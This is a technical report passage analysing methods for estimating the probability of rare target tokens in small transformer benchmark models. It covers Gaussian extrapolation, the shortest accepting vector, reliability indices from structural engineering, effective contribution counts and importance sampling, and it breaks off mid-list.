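A transformer computes its logits from a final activation vector $v$, which has 512 entries in the benchmark models. The logit of token $i$ is the dot product $w_i \cdot v$, where $w_i$ is the token's weight vector in the unembedding matrix. The target token therefore has the highest logit in some region of a 512-dimensional space, and the evaluator can measure how far that region lies from typical activations.

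Ordinary distance would be misleading, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Wu and Hilton therefore whiten them. If $\bar v$ is the mean activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, they choose a matrix $A$ with $AA^\top = \Sigma$ and define

$$u = A^{-1}(v - \bar v).$$

The whitened activations $u$ have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, so one unit of length is always one standard deviation.

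The target scores higher than token $i$ when $(w_t - w_i) \cdot v > 0$. This inequality is linear in $u$, so it holds in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The target's *acceptance region* $S$ is the set of $u$ for which it scores higher than all 48,261 other tokens, so $S$ is the intersection of that many half-spaces. This makes $S$ convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The shortest accepting vector $u^*$ is the point of $S$ nearest the origin, and its length $r$ is the second distance.

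With one competitor, the distance from the origin to the half-space is the mean shortfall in the target's logit divided by the standard deviation of the difference between the two logits. This is $z$ for that pair of tokens. With many competitors, $r$ is at least the largest of these pairwise distances, because $u^*$ must lie in every half-space.

Wu and Hilton find the vector approximately with an algorithm of repeated projections:

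1. Start from an arbitrary point.
2. Pick a random half-space that does not contain the point, and move the point to the nearest place in that half-space.
3. Repeat until the point lies in all the half-spaces, up to a small tolerance. Repeated projections onto convex sets eventually converge to a point that they share.
4. Multiply the point by 0.99, which pulls it towards the origin, and return to step 2.
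5. After 200 steps, stop the next time the point lies in $S$.

The returned vector may be longer than $u^*$ but, apart from the tolerance, not shorter. At $r = 6$, a vector 1% too long would make the Gaussian tail at its length about 30% too small. An evaluator who needs the length itself can treat the problem as a quadratic programme, which standard solvers handle exactly. Wu and Hilton use only the vector's direction, in an estimator called Quadratic Logit Decomposition.

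### An upper bound for Gaussian activations

If the whitened activations were jointly Gaussian, the target's probability would be at most $Q(r)$, where $r$ is the length of the shortest accepting vector and $Q$ is the upper tail probability of the standard Gaussian.

First, every point $u$ in $S$ satisfies $u \cdot u^* \ge r^2$. Suppose some point did not. Because $S$ is convex, it contains the points $u^* + \varepsilon(u - u^*)$ for small positive $\varepsilon$, and their squared length is

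$$r^2 + 2\varepsilon\,(u \cdot u^* - r^2) + \varepsilon^2 \lVert u - u^* \rVert^2.$$

The middle term would be negative and would outweigh the last one for small enough $\varepsilon$. The region would then contain a vector shorter than $u^*$, which contradicts the choice of $u^*$.

Second, let $d = u^*/r$ be the unit vector in the same direction. The first step places the whole of $S$ inside the half-space where $u \cdot d \ge r$, so

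$$P(u \in S) \le P(u \cdot d \ge r) = Q(r).$$

The final equality holds because any single direction of a whitened Gaussian is a standard Gaussian variable.

Only that equality uses the Gaussian assumption. The inequality before it holds for any distribution and reduces a 512-dimensional problem to the tail of a single number, $u \cdot d$. However, the bound is very weak without an assumption about how $u \cdot d$ is distributed. Whitening guarantees only that $u \cdot d$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so Cantelli's inequality limits the probability to $1/(1 + r^2)$. At $r = 6$ this is 2.7%, compared with $10^{-9}$ under a Gaussian.

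### The reliability index in structural engineering

Structural engineers have used both distances for decades. They define a safety margin that is positive when the structure is safe and negative when the structure fails. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (Sudret, 2012) gives the index that Cornell proposed in 1969, which is the mean of the safety margin divided by its standard deviation. This is $z$ with the sign convention reversed.

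Sudret notes that Cornell's index has a well-known defect. It changes when engineers rewrite the margin, even if the set of failures stays the same. The same problem arises with language models. Suppose the logit margin $m$ is Gaussian with mean −12 and standard deviation 2, so its mean is $z = 6$ standard deviations below 0. The ratio of the target's softmax probability to its strongest competitor's is $e^m$, which exceeds 1 exactly when $m$ exceeds 0. However, the mean of this ratio is about 3,000 of its standard deviations below 1. Logits are the right scale here because their margin was defined as Gaussian, but an evaluator cannot assume this of a real model.

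Hasofer and Lind removed the defect in 1974. Their reliability index, usually written $\beta$, is the shortest distance from the origin to the failure surface after the uncertain inputs are transformed into independent standard Gaussians. It depends only on which inputs cause failure. *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (2023) describes the nearest point as the one on the failure surface with the greatest probability density. Wu and Hilton describe their vector similarly, as the most likely activation under a Gaussian, given that the model outputs the target.

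The first-order reliability method replaces the failure surface with a flat one at the nearest point and takes $Q(\beta)$ as the failure probability. It was accurate in a worked case from *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025), where it gave $\beta = 2.74$ and a failure probability of $3.07 \times 10^{-3}$, compared with $2.87 \times 10^{-3}$ from ten million random samples. The failure in that case is much less rare than the benchmark's targets. According to the same work, the method may be less accurate when the surface is highly curved or has several nearest points.

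Engineers also have an advantage because they specify distributions for loads and materials and can transform those distributions into exact Gaussians. Whitening a language model's activations matches only a Gaussian's means, variances and correlations. As Parulekar and Liu stress, uncorrelated activations can still depend on one another, so $Q(r)$ is not a guaranteed bound for a real model.

A single target token has a convex acceptance region, so it has only one nearest point. A broader definition of harm may combine several such regions, each with its own nearest point. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) describes a system that fails if one standard Gaussian variable exceeds 5 or another falls below −4. The true failure probability is about $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$, but a sampling method that converged on the farther point estimated it as $2.87 \times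 10^{-7}$. An evaluator who counts any of several tokens as harmful should compute the distance to each token's region separately.

### When the strongest competitor changes

The target's strongest competitor can change from prompt to prompt, and the highest of several Gaussian logits is not Gaussian. The margin therefore isn't Gaussian even if every logit is.

In an invented case with two competitors, the target beats the first when $u_1 > 4$ and the second when $u_2 > 4$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent standard Gaussians. Each pairwise distance is only 4, but the shortest vector for which the target beats both is $(4, 4)$, with length $r = 5.66$. The bound $Q(r)$ is $7.7 \times 10^{-9}$, and the true probability is $Q(4)^2$, or $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$.

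The margin in this case is the smaller of $u_1 - 4$ and $u_2 - 4$. Its mean is −4.56 and its standard deviation is 0.83, which gives $z = 5.53$ and a Gaussian estimate of $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$. This is 16 times too high, although the activations are exactly Gaussian and the mean and standard deviation are exact. The smaller of the two values is negatively skewed, so the Gaussian formula overstates the upper tail.

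The shortest vector is a better measure here because it accounts for both competitors, but it gives only the distance to the nearest point and does not reflect how quickly the region narrows around it. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) describes Breitung's second-order correction, which fits a parabolic surface at the nearest point. The correction suits smooth surfaces, but an acceptance region built from half-spaces has flat faces and sharp corners, and a parabolic surface cannot represent the corner at $(4, 4)$.

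### When the inputs form clusters

An input distribution may mix groups of prompts with different typical margins. In the benchmark, the "He screamed" and "She screamed" prompts could form two such groups. The patterned prompts end with a random letter followed by "for", and a target word beginning with R could come much closer to being the model's output when that letter is R.

Pooling such groups can distort $z$ in either direction. Suppose half the prompts have a mean margin of −12 and the other half −9, and the margin is Gaussian with standard deviation 1.5 within each half. The two means are 8 and 6 standard deviations from zero. Pooling the prompts adds the difference between the means to the spread, which raises the standard deviation to 2.12 and lowers $z$ to 4.95. The Gaussian formula then gives $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$, about 750 times the true probability of $4.9 \times 10^{-10}$.

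Now suppose 99% of prompts have a mean margin of −12 and 1% have a mean margin of −6. The 1% are only 4 standard deviations from zero and produce nearly all the target outputs. The true probability is therefore $0.01 \times Q(4)$, or $3.2 \times 10^{-7}$. But these prompts barely affect the pooled mean and standard deviation, so the pooled $z$ is 7.40 and the Gaussian estimate is $7.0 \times 10^{-14}$, which is 4.5 million times too low.

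If the evaluator can identify the clusters, the estimate becomes $\sum_k p_k\,Q(z_k)$, where $p_k$ is the share of cluster $k$ and $z_k$ is its separate distance. This is exact in both examples. The small cluster would supply about 655 of 65,536 random prompts, enough to measure its mean and standard deviation well. Using the shortest accepting vector does not avoid the error from pooling, because whitening uses the same pooled mean and covariance. With one competitor, $r$ equals the pooled $z$ and is wrong by the same amount.

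### When the target cannot win

Some tokens can never have the highest logit. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) call these tokens *unargmaxable* in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. In a model without bias terms (fixed amounts added to each logit), this happens when a token's weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, meaning it is a weighted average of them. The token's logit is then the same weighted average of the other tokens' logits, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The acceptance region is empty and the true probability is zero, but the margin still has a mean and a standard deviation, and therefore a finite $z$.

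Unargmaxable tokens can arise because a model has far more tokens than activation dimensions, but *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that two dimensions are enough in principle for any token to come first. Grivas and colleagues found no unargmaxable tokens in seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2, but found some in 13 of 143 translation models, mostly among rare or garbled word pieces. Their exact test uses linear programming to look for an activation that satisfies all the inequalities, and an evaluator could run it before estimating a probability. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) explains that outside users can also find such tokens, using only the outputs a provider makes available. Each of the benchmark's targets came first at least five times in the $2^{32}$ reference prompts, so none is unargmaxable.

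Normalisation limits the logits in a different way. Almost all current language models rescale their final activations to a fixed length before computing logits. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that this places the activations on a sphere and the logits on a high-dimensional ellipse, so every logit has a maximum. In a model without bias terms, which token has the highest logit depends only on the direction of the activation vector, so fixing the vector's length excludes no token. Grivas and colleagues explain that with a bias term, a token might have the highest logit only within a bounded region that the activations never reach. Many normalisation layers add a learned offset, which has the same effect as a bias.

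The fixed length also makes the tail thinner than a Gaussian's before the maximum. If activations were spread evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions, none could lie more than 22.6 standard deviations out in any direction, and a Gaussian would overestimate the probability of exceeding 6 standard deviations by a factor of 1.9. In 100 dimensions the factor would be about 60, and in 36 dimensions no activation could lie more than 6 standard deviations out. Real activations are spread less evenly, and Parulekar and Liu confirm that a few dimensions in the benchmark models vary far more than the rest. The effect on a particular target will depend on which dimensions its margin uses.

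Parulekar and Liu compute the margin from activations before normalisation and apply the normalisation inside the formula, so the activations they generate don't have to lie on the sphere. They acknowledge that an extreme activation may not correspond to any actual prompt, a limitation of every method of this kind. A short accepting vector therefore doesn't prove that the target can occur.

### Comparing measured distance with true probability

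Once the true probability $p$ is known, the evaluator can compare the measured $z$ with the Gaussian-equivalent distance,

$$z_G = Q^{-1}(p).$$

Engineers call this quantity the generalised reliability index. In the geotechnical case above, the probability from random sampling gives an index of 2.76, compared with 2.74 from the geometric method.

The gap $z - z_G$ gives the extrapolation error in standard deviations. It is positive when the Gaussian formula understates the risk and negative when the formula overstates it.

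| Example | Measured $z$ | $z_G$ | Gap | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 token positions | 6.06 | 4.82 | +1.24 | about 1,000 times too low |
| 100 exponentials, signs reversed | 6.00 | 7.92 | −1.92 | 820,000 times too high |
| Two competitors | 5.53 | 6.00 | −0.47 | 16 times too high |
| Two equal clusters | 4.95 | 6.11 | −1.16 | 750 times too high |
| Small cluster near zero | 7.40 | 4.98 | +2.42 | 4.5 million times too low |

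The same gap causes a larger error further out. A gap of +0.5 makes the estimate about 11 times too low when the true probability is $10^{-5}$, and about 25 times too low when it is $10^{-9}$. For a sum of many light-tailed terms, the first correction gives a gap of roughly $\gamma z^2/6$, so the gap grows with distance even when the skewness $\gamma$ is fixed.

The benchmark measures $z_G$ quite precisely, even for its rarest tokens. The 48% standard error at a probability of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to an error of only about 0.08 in $z_G$. Even with the 0.017 error from sampling $z$, a gap of more than about 0.2 between $z$ and $z_G$ probably reflects the shape of the margin's distribution rather than noise.

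The gap does not show what caused the error. The 36 token positions and the small cluster both have positive gaps and skewed margins, but the skew comes from having few contributions in the first case and from mixing two kinds of prompt in the second.

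## How many contributions does a margin effectively have?

The limit theorems depend on $n$, the number of independent terms in a sum, but a language model's margin has no predefined $n$. An evaluator can split the margin into terms in several ways, and the terms may differ greatly in size or depend on one another. An *effective contribution count* is the number of equal, independent terms that would make a sum as close to Gaussian as the actual margin. Several formulas can provide such a count, and they can give very different values for the same sum.

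### Counts from the sizes of the terms

Suppose for now that the terms are independent, and let $s_i$ be the share of the total variance that comes from term $i$. The *participation ratio* is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) applies this formula to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix to measure how many dimensions a set of neural responses occupies. With $n$ equal terms, the ratio is $n$. If one term shrinks a little, the ratio falls to between $n-1$ and $n$, so it behaves like a count that can be fractional.

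If one term of a sum holds half the variance and fifty others hold 1% each, the participation ratio of the 51 terms is $1/(0.25 + 0.005)$, or about 3.9. Another common measure, the exponential of the entropy of the shares, $\exp(-\sum_i s_i \log s_i)$, gives 14.1. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that the participation ratio never exceeds this second measure, and that the two are equal when all the non-zero shares are equal.

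*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that the entropy count is more sensitive to small terms. If 5,000 small terms, rather than 50, shared half the variance, the entropy count would rise from 14 to 141, but the participation ratio only from 3.9 to 4.0.

For judging a tail, the participation ratio has a more direct justification. Fourth cumulants add, so if every term has the same excess kurtosis $\kappa_1$, the sum has excess kurtosis

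$$\kappa = \kappa_1 \sum_i s_i^2,$$

which is $\kappa_1$ divided by the participation ratio. The same argument for skewness gives $\gamma = \gamma_1 \sum_i s_i^{3/2}$. The matching count is then $1/\left(\sum_i s_i^{3/2}\right)^2$, or 6.1 in the example. So even when all the terms have the same shape, skewness and kurtosis lead to different counts.

The *Lyapunov ratio* includes the shapes of the terms as well as their sizes:

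$$L = \frac{\sum_i E|X_i - \mu_i|^3}{\sigma^3},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean of term $i$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sum. It takes the place of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ in the Berry–Esseen bound when the terms have different distributions, so $1/L^2$ can serve as a count. For the 51 terms, it is 6.1 if each term takes two values with equal chance, 2.4 if each is Gaussian, and 1.05 if each is exponential.

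However, we cannot tell from these counts alone whether the Gaussian tail formula is accurate. The sum of two independent Gaussian terms is exactly Gaussian, so the formula is correct at every distance, even though two terms with equal variances have a participation ratio of 2 and a Lyapunov count of only 0.8. The sum of 100 equal exponential terms has a participation ratio of 100, but its true tail at $z = 6$ is 146 times the Gaussian one.

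### Counts from the margin's own shape

An evaluator can also work backwards from the skewness $\gamma$ and excess kurtosis $\kappa$ of the whole margin. This requires a reference shape for the terms. If each term had skewness $\gamma_1$ and excess kurtosis $\kappa_1$, the counts would be

$$n_\gamma = \left(\frac{\gamma_1}{\gamma}\right)^2, \qquad n_\kappa = \frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa}.$$

The table applies these formulas to the 51-term example, with an exponential term as the reference ($\gamma_1 = 2$, $\kappa_1 = 6$). The rows differ only in the shapes of the terms. The variance shares stay the same, so the participation ratio is 3.9 in every row.

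| Large term | Fifty small terms | $\gamma$ | $\kappa$ | $n_\gamma$ | $n_\kappa$ | True tail ÷ Gaussian at $z=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| Gaussian | exponential | 0.10 | 0.03 | 400 | 200 | 29 |
| exponential | Gaussian | 0.71 | 1.50 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 127,000 |
| exponential | exponential | 0.81 | 1.53 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 134,000 |

The counts from the margin's shape reflect the size of the Gaussian approximation's error, which the participation ratio cannot do. In the second row, the true tail is 29 times the Gaussian one, between the factors of 19 for 400 equal exponential terms and 48 for 200. In the last row, six equal exponential terms would give a factor of 43,000 and four would give 94,000, both within about a factor of three of the true value.

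These counts also have weaknesses. Skewness can cancel. For example, the difference between two independent exponentials has no skewness and an excess kurtosis of 3, so $n_\gamma$ is infinite while $n_\kappa$ is 2. A negative excess kurtosis makes $n_\kappa$ negative. The reference shape is arbitrary, and choosing a reference skewness of 1 instead of 2 would divide $n_\gamma$ by four. An evaluator who has measured $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ can put them straight into Cramér's corrections without computing a count.

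The general form of Cramér's theorem also does without a count of terms. It replaces $\sqrt{n}$ with a parameter $\Delta$ that bounds the cumulants, so $\Delta^2$ acts as a count, but its value depends on the exact form of the bound. *Probabilistic Limit Theorems Induced by the Zeros of Polynomials* (2022) allows the $j$th cumulant to be as large as $j!/\Delta^{j-2}$, which gives $\Delta^2 = 100$ for the sum of 100 exponentials. The stricter condition from Döring and colleagues, with $(j-2)!$ in place of $j!$, gives 25. Samples cannot confirm either condition, because each involves cumulants of every order.

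### Splitting the margin by input position

The benchmark draws each token of a prompt independently, so input positions are the most natural source of independent terms. But the margin is a complicated function of all the tokens together, and the effect of one token may depend on the others. The *Hoeffding decomposition*, also known as the functional analysis of variance, separates these effects. For a prompt with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and mean margin $\mu$,

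$$m(x) = \mu + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \cdots,$$

with

$$f_i(x_i) = E[m \mid x_i] - \mu, \qquad f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) = E[m \mid x_i, x_j] - f_i(x_i) - f_j(x_j) - \mu.$$

The function $f_i$ gives the average effect of the token at position $i$. The function $f_{ij}$ gives whatever a pair of tokens adds beyond their separate effects, and later terms do the same for larger groups. When the tokens are independent, all the terms are uncorrelated and their variances sum to the variance of the margin. The individual effects $f_i$ are also independent, so the limit theorems apply to their sum. The theorems may not apply to the sum of the interactions, because different interactions can involve the same token.

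An evaluator can estimate the variance of $f_i$ by running pairs of prompts that share the token at position $i$ and differ randomly everywhere else, because the covariance between the two margins equals that variance. Splitting 65,536 model calls among 33 positions allows about 1,900 pairs for each, if one set of prompts serves as the first member of every pair. The standard error of each estimate is then about 2.3% of the margin's total variance. An equal share would be 3%, so an evaluator could detect a dominant position with this many calls but could not measure many small ones well. Subtracting the sum of the 33 estimates from the total variance would give the share due to interactions, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

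Wu and Hilton give an example of an interaction in which the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are identical. If those tokens are drawn uniformly and independently from the same 16 characters, the second matches the first with probability 1/16 whatever the first is, so neither token has an average effect of its own. All the variance comes from the interaction between them, and a count of individual effects would miss it.

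Interactions can also make the participation ratio seriously misleading. Suppose 34 positions each carry $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and the margin is a constant plus the sum of the products of all 561 pairs. The products have equal variances and any two of them are independent, so the participation ratio is 561. But the sum of the products is exactly $(T^2 - 34)/2$, where $T$ is the sum of the 34 values, so the margin depends only on $T$. The sum of the products has a skewness of 2.7 and exceeds 6 standard deviations with probability 0.0029, about 3 million times the Gaussian value.

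Interactions are less harmful when each shares variables with only a few others. Döring and colleagues discuss a sum of products of neighbours, $X_1X_2 + X_2X_3 + \cdots$, in which each product shares a variable with at most two others. Such a sum still approaches a Gaussian as terms are added. A transformer's attention mechanism can combine information from distant positions, so its interactions may not be this local.

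Evidence on how much interactions between tokens matter in the benchmark is indirect. Wu and Hilton compare two importance samplers. One treats positions as independent and scores tokens by their average linear effect, and it does better on smaller models. The other allows for interactions and does better on larger models. They believe this is because larger models are harder to approximate with linear functions and more likely to respond to combinations of tokens. If so, the individual effects of tokens describe the 1-layer model's margin better than the 4-layer model's.

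### Splitting the margin by model component

A transformer's final activation is the sum of the initial token embedding and the outputs of the attention heads, which move information between positions, and the feed-forward layers. *Direct logit attribution* uses this sum to split the target's lead over a fixed competitor $i$ into one contribution per component. Component $k$, with output $c_k$, contributes $(w_t - w_i) \cdot c_k$, where $w_t$ and $w_i$ are the unembedding vectors of the target and the competitor. If the evaluator first applies each prompt's normalisation factor to every component, these contributions add up to the difference between the two logits, apart from any constant offset.

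Sometimes a few components account for most of a model's performance on a task. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, predicts the third letter of an acronym. The study traced the task to a small number of heads, and logit attribution showed that one of them was the main source of the model's mistakes. The margin may therefore have few effective contributions on that task, though the study used chosen prompts and did not measure how a margin varies over random ones.

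The contributions are additive but not independent, because every component responds to the same prompt and later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input. A count based on their variances can therefore be too high or too low. Twelve components that always made identical contributions would have a participation ratio of 12, even though they act as a single term. If two components each have variance 100 and cancel exactly, while ten independent components each have variance 1, the participation ratio is 2.2, even though the margin depends on ten equal terms.

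Cancellation of this kind does occur. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes it in GELU-4L, a model trained by Neel Nanda that appears to be the benchmark's 4-layer model. Later components there remove information that an earlier one wrote, which the paper calls "erasure", so the earlier component's direct attribution can be misleading. The paper recommends using varied prompts and activation patching, which replaces a component's output and measures the effect on the rest of the model. Patching captures indirect effects as well as direct ones, but it does not make the components independent.

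In principle, an evaluator can account for the dependence exactly. Döring and colleagues express each cumulant of a sum of dependent terms as the sum of all the terms' *mixed cumulants*, which generalise covariance to groups of three or more variables. With 40 components, the margin's third cumulant is a sum over 64,000 ordered triples. The evaluator could instead measure that cumulant directly from the margin, so the breakdown is more useful for finding the source of the skewness than for estimating its size.

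### Splitting the margin by activation coordinate

Whitened activations might seem to solve the problem, since their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances. With a single competitor and a model that is linear after the final activation, the margin is

$$m = \mu + \sigma \sum_{k=1}^{512} d_k u_k,$$

where $u_k$ are the whitened coordinates and $d$ is a vector of length 1. Coordinate $k$ supplies a share $d_k^2$ of the variance, so the participation ratio is $1/\sum_k d_k^4$.

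This number depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating the axes of the whitened space leaves the coordinates uncorrelated with equal variances, so no set of axes is the correct one. The participation ratio is 1 if one axis points along $d$ and 512 if $d$ has equal components along all the axes. Other rotations give every value in between, but no rotation changes the margin or its probability of exceeding zero. Wu and Hilton's algorithm uses a Cholesky decomposition, so listing the activation dimensions in a different order could change the number. The participation ratio of the whitened covariance matrix cannot be used instead, because it is 512 for every target token.

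The coordinates could be considered separate contributions only if they were independent, and whitening does not establish that. Treating them as independent anyway can be a reasonable first guess. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe this as a default estimate to be revised after noticing a connection. In their example, treating "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" as independent gives an estimate for the number of twin primes that known corrections raise by only about 30%. The same assumption about $x$ and $x+1$ predicts infinitely many prime pairs, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3.

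Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each whitened activation into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, and similarly assumes that the two parts are independent. With many more samples, the method's performance improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to a poor independence assumption, since the errors from having too few samples should have disappeared.

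The choice of axes can matter even for an estimator that never computes a count. Parulekar and Liu model each whitened coordinate as an independent Student t variable with 5 degrees of freedom, which has an excess kurtosis of 6. Under this model, a linear margin has an excess kurtosis of 6 if it lies along one axis, but only 0.012 if it is spread evenly over all 512. They acknowledge that the model can miss dependence between coordinates, including a tendency to take extreme values together.

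### Comparing the count with the distance

Of these three splits, only the one by input position starts from independent quantities, so it is the best basis for roughly placing the benchmark. Wu and Hilton do not place their targets in any of the three ranges, so the placement below is this report's own calculation from their prompt lengths.

In the large-deviation range, $z$ is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, so the table shows the benchmark's Gaussian-equivalent distances, 4.26 and 6.00, divided by the square root of the number of positions. For the patterned prompts, that number includes only the ten tokens that vary (nine words and the final letter). The other rows count every token, including any fixed ones, so their ratios are, if anything, too low.

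| Prompts | Positions | Ratio at $10^{-5}$ | Ratio at $10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python tokens, ending in a colon or starting with "if" | 34 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| Hexadecimal strings; capitalised word pieces | 33 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| English words | 26 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| Spanish tokens | 25 | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| "He screamed" or "She screamed" | 21 | 0.93 | 1.31 |
| Patterned letters and words | 10 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

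For equal and independent contributions, the ratio is the number of standard deviations by which the average position must shift to produce the target. A shift of about one standard deviation at every position is substantial. The 36-position example had a similar ratio, 1.01, and the Gaussian formula's estimate there was about 1,000 times too low. By this measure, the benchmark's targets look like large deviations. Unequal contributions would make the effective count smaller and the ratios larger.

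The $n^{1/6}$ rule leads to a similar conclusion, since $n^{1/6}$ is only 1.8 for 34 positions. A sum would need about 6,000 terms just for $n^{1/6}$ to equal $z$ at a probability of $10^{-5}$, and about 47,000 at $10^{-9}$.

Those numbers only indicate scale, because the rule leaves out a constant that depends on the terms. When $n = z^6$, the skewness correction multiplies the tail by $e^{\gamma_1/6}$, an error of about 2% for terms with skewness 0.1 and 40% for terms with skewness 2. If the individual contributions were close to Gaussian, 34 could be enough. A position that draws from thousands of possible tokens might well make such a contribution, but nobody has published the distributions needed to check this.

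Interactions make the placement even less certain. The 34 individual effects and 561 pairwise interactions total 595 terms. If all were independent, the ratio at $10^{-9}$ would fall from 1.03 to 0.25, which would look much more like a moderate deviation. But the interactions still come from only 34 random tokens, and in the example of $+1$ and $-1$ values they behaved like a single skewed term. The position count is therefore a reason to distrust the Gaussian formula on this benchmark, but it doesn't show how large the error is or whether the formula overstates or understates the risk.

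The skewness of the whole margin avoids these difficulties because it reflects every interaction and does not depend on a choice of terms. To keep the first correction below 0.1, the absolute skewness must be less than $0.6/z^3$, which is 0.0077 at $z = 4.26$ and 0.0028 at $z = 6$. Both limits are below the standard error of a skewness estimated from 65,536 prompts, which is about 0.01 when the margin is nearly Gaussian.

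## How did Gaussian extrapolation compare with importance sampling?

An evaluator can use position counts and cumulants to spot when a Gaussian tail may be wrong, but not to measure how well extrapolation works on real margins. Wu and Hilton could measure this because their benchmark has a reference probability for every target. They compared two methods that extrapolate from ordinary prompts with two that search for prompts that make the model output the target. They also scored a constant baseline, which assigns the same probability to every target.

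### Gaussian Logit Difference

GLD takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the margin over random prompts. It does not insert them into the exact Gaussian tail formula. Wu and Hilton use

$$\hat p = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{a\mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}\right)^2 + b\right] + c,$$

which has the shape of a Gaussian density. Alignment Research Center explains that the density approximates the tail area well at large distances.

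Wu and Hilton fit the four parameters $a$, $b$, $c$ and $\varepsilon$ rather than deriving them from theory. For each input distribution, they choose the values that minimise the loss across all its targets. The fit therefore uses the reference probabilities that GLD is supposed to estimate.

Changing $a$ scales every distance by the same factor, and changing $b$ does the same to every Gaussian estimate. The parameter $\varepsilon$ adds a fixed amount to every standard deviation, and a positive $c$ sets a minimum estimate. With $a = 0.71$, $b = -2.6$ and $\varepsilon = c = 0$, the formula reproduces the ordinary Gaussian tail to within about 20% for probabilities from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$. Fitting can change these values if applying the same correction to every estimate would help. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ were useless, fitting could make the exponential nearly zero and leave only the constant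 $c$.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

QLD grew out of an attempt to model the logits as Gaussian. Hilton recalled that the Gaussian body of the distribution did not capture its tails, and that the useful part of the attempt was splitting the activations in two. QLD collects $n$ whitened activations and writes each as $u = u_d + u_\perp$, where $u_d$ lies along the direction $d$ of the shortest accepting vector and $u_\perp$ is the remainder. It then pairs every $u_d$ with every $u_\perp$, as if they were independent, and estimates the probability as the share of the $n^2$ combinations that lie in the acceptance region. With 65,536 activations there are about 4.3 billion combinations, so the smallest positive estimate is $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$. Because the acceptance region is convex, the values of $u_d$ that land in it when combined with a given $u_\perp$ form an interval, so the program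 can sort the sampled values and count those in the interval without checking each combination.

Recombining the samples cannot produce a component along $d$ larger than the largest already sampled. The proof of the Gaussian upper bound showed that every accepting activation has a component of at least $r$ along $d$, where $r$ is the length of the shortest accepting vector. So, apart from small errors in locating that vector, QLD can return a positive estimate only if at least one sampled activation has a component that large. If the component were Gaussian, the largest of 65,536 values would typically be about 4.2. Yet Parulekar and Liu report that QLD avoids the zero estimates that affect the importance samplers. For most targets, then, either $r$ is not much above 4 or the activations have a heavier tail than a Gaussian along $d$.

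A target can have a short accepting vector and still be very rare, because the remainder must also take a suitable value. Alignment Research Center says that QLD should work well when the two parts are independent and contribute about equally to the behaviour. If a probability of $10^{-9}$ were split equally, each part would be suitable in roughly 1 in 30,000 samples, which is often enough to expect suitable values among 65,536 samples.

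### The two importance samplers

Importance sampling draws prompts from a replacement distribution $q$ that makes the target more common. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$ under the input distribution, the true probability is

$$p = E_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{M(x) = t\}\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the model outputs the target and 0 otherwise. The evaluator gives each successful prompt the weight $\pi(x)/q(x)$, gives the others zero, and takes the average.

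The invented example of 36 token positions shows how many samples importance sampling can save. Suppose we raise each position's chance of contributing from 0.1 to 15/36, so that the average number of contributions is the 15 needed to win. The target then wins on more than half of the samples. With 1,000 samples, the reweighted estimate of the true probability, $7.1 \times 10^{-7}$, has a standard error of about 7%. Plain counting would need about 300 million prompts to be as precise.

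In that example the best tilt is obvious, because every position adds a known amount to the margin. *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) estimates those amounts for a transformer. It keeps the positions independent and changes the distribution of the token at position $i$ from $\pi_i$ to

$$q_i(x_i) \propto \pi_i(x_i)\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right).$$

The score $s_i(x_i)$ comes from the gradient of the target's logit, averaged over prompts from the tilted distribution. It is a linear estimate of how much placing token $x_i$ at position $i$ would raise that logit. The temperature $T$ controls the strength of the tilt and is separate from the temperature used to generate text. Lowering $T$ moves the samples away from ordinary prompts and concentrates them on high-scoring tokens.

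*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) tilts whole prompts instead:

$$q(x) \propto \pi(x)\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell_t(x)}{T}\right),$$

where $\ell_t(x)$ is the target's actual logit. This captures combinations of tokens, but $q$ no longer splits into separate distributions for each position, so nobody can sample from it directly. MHIS uses a Markov chain, a random walk in which each prompt depends only on the one before it. At each step the method does the following:

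1. Pick a random position in the current prompt.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the token there.
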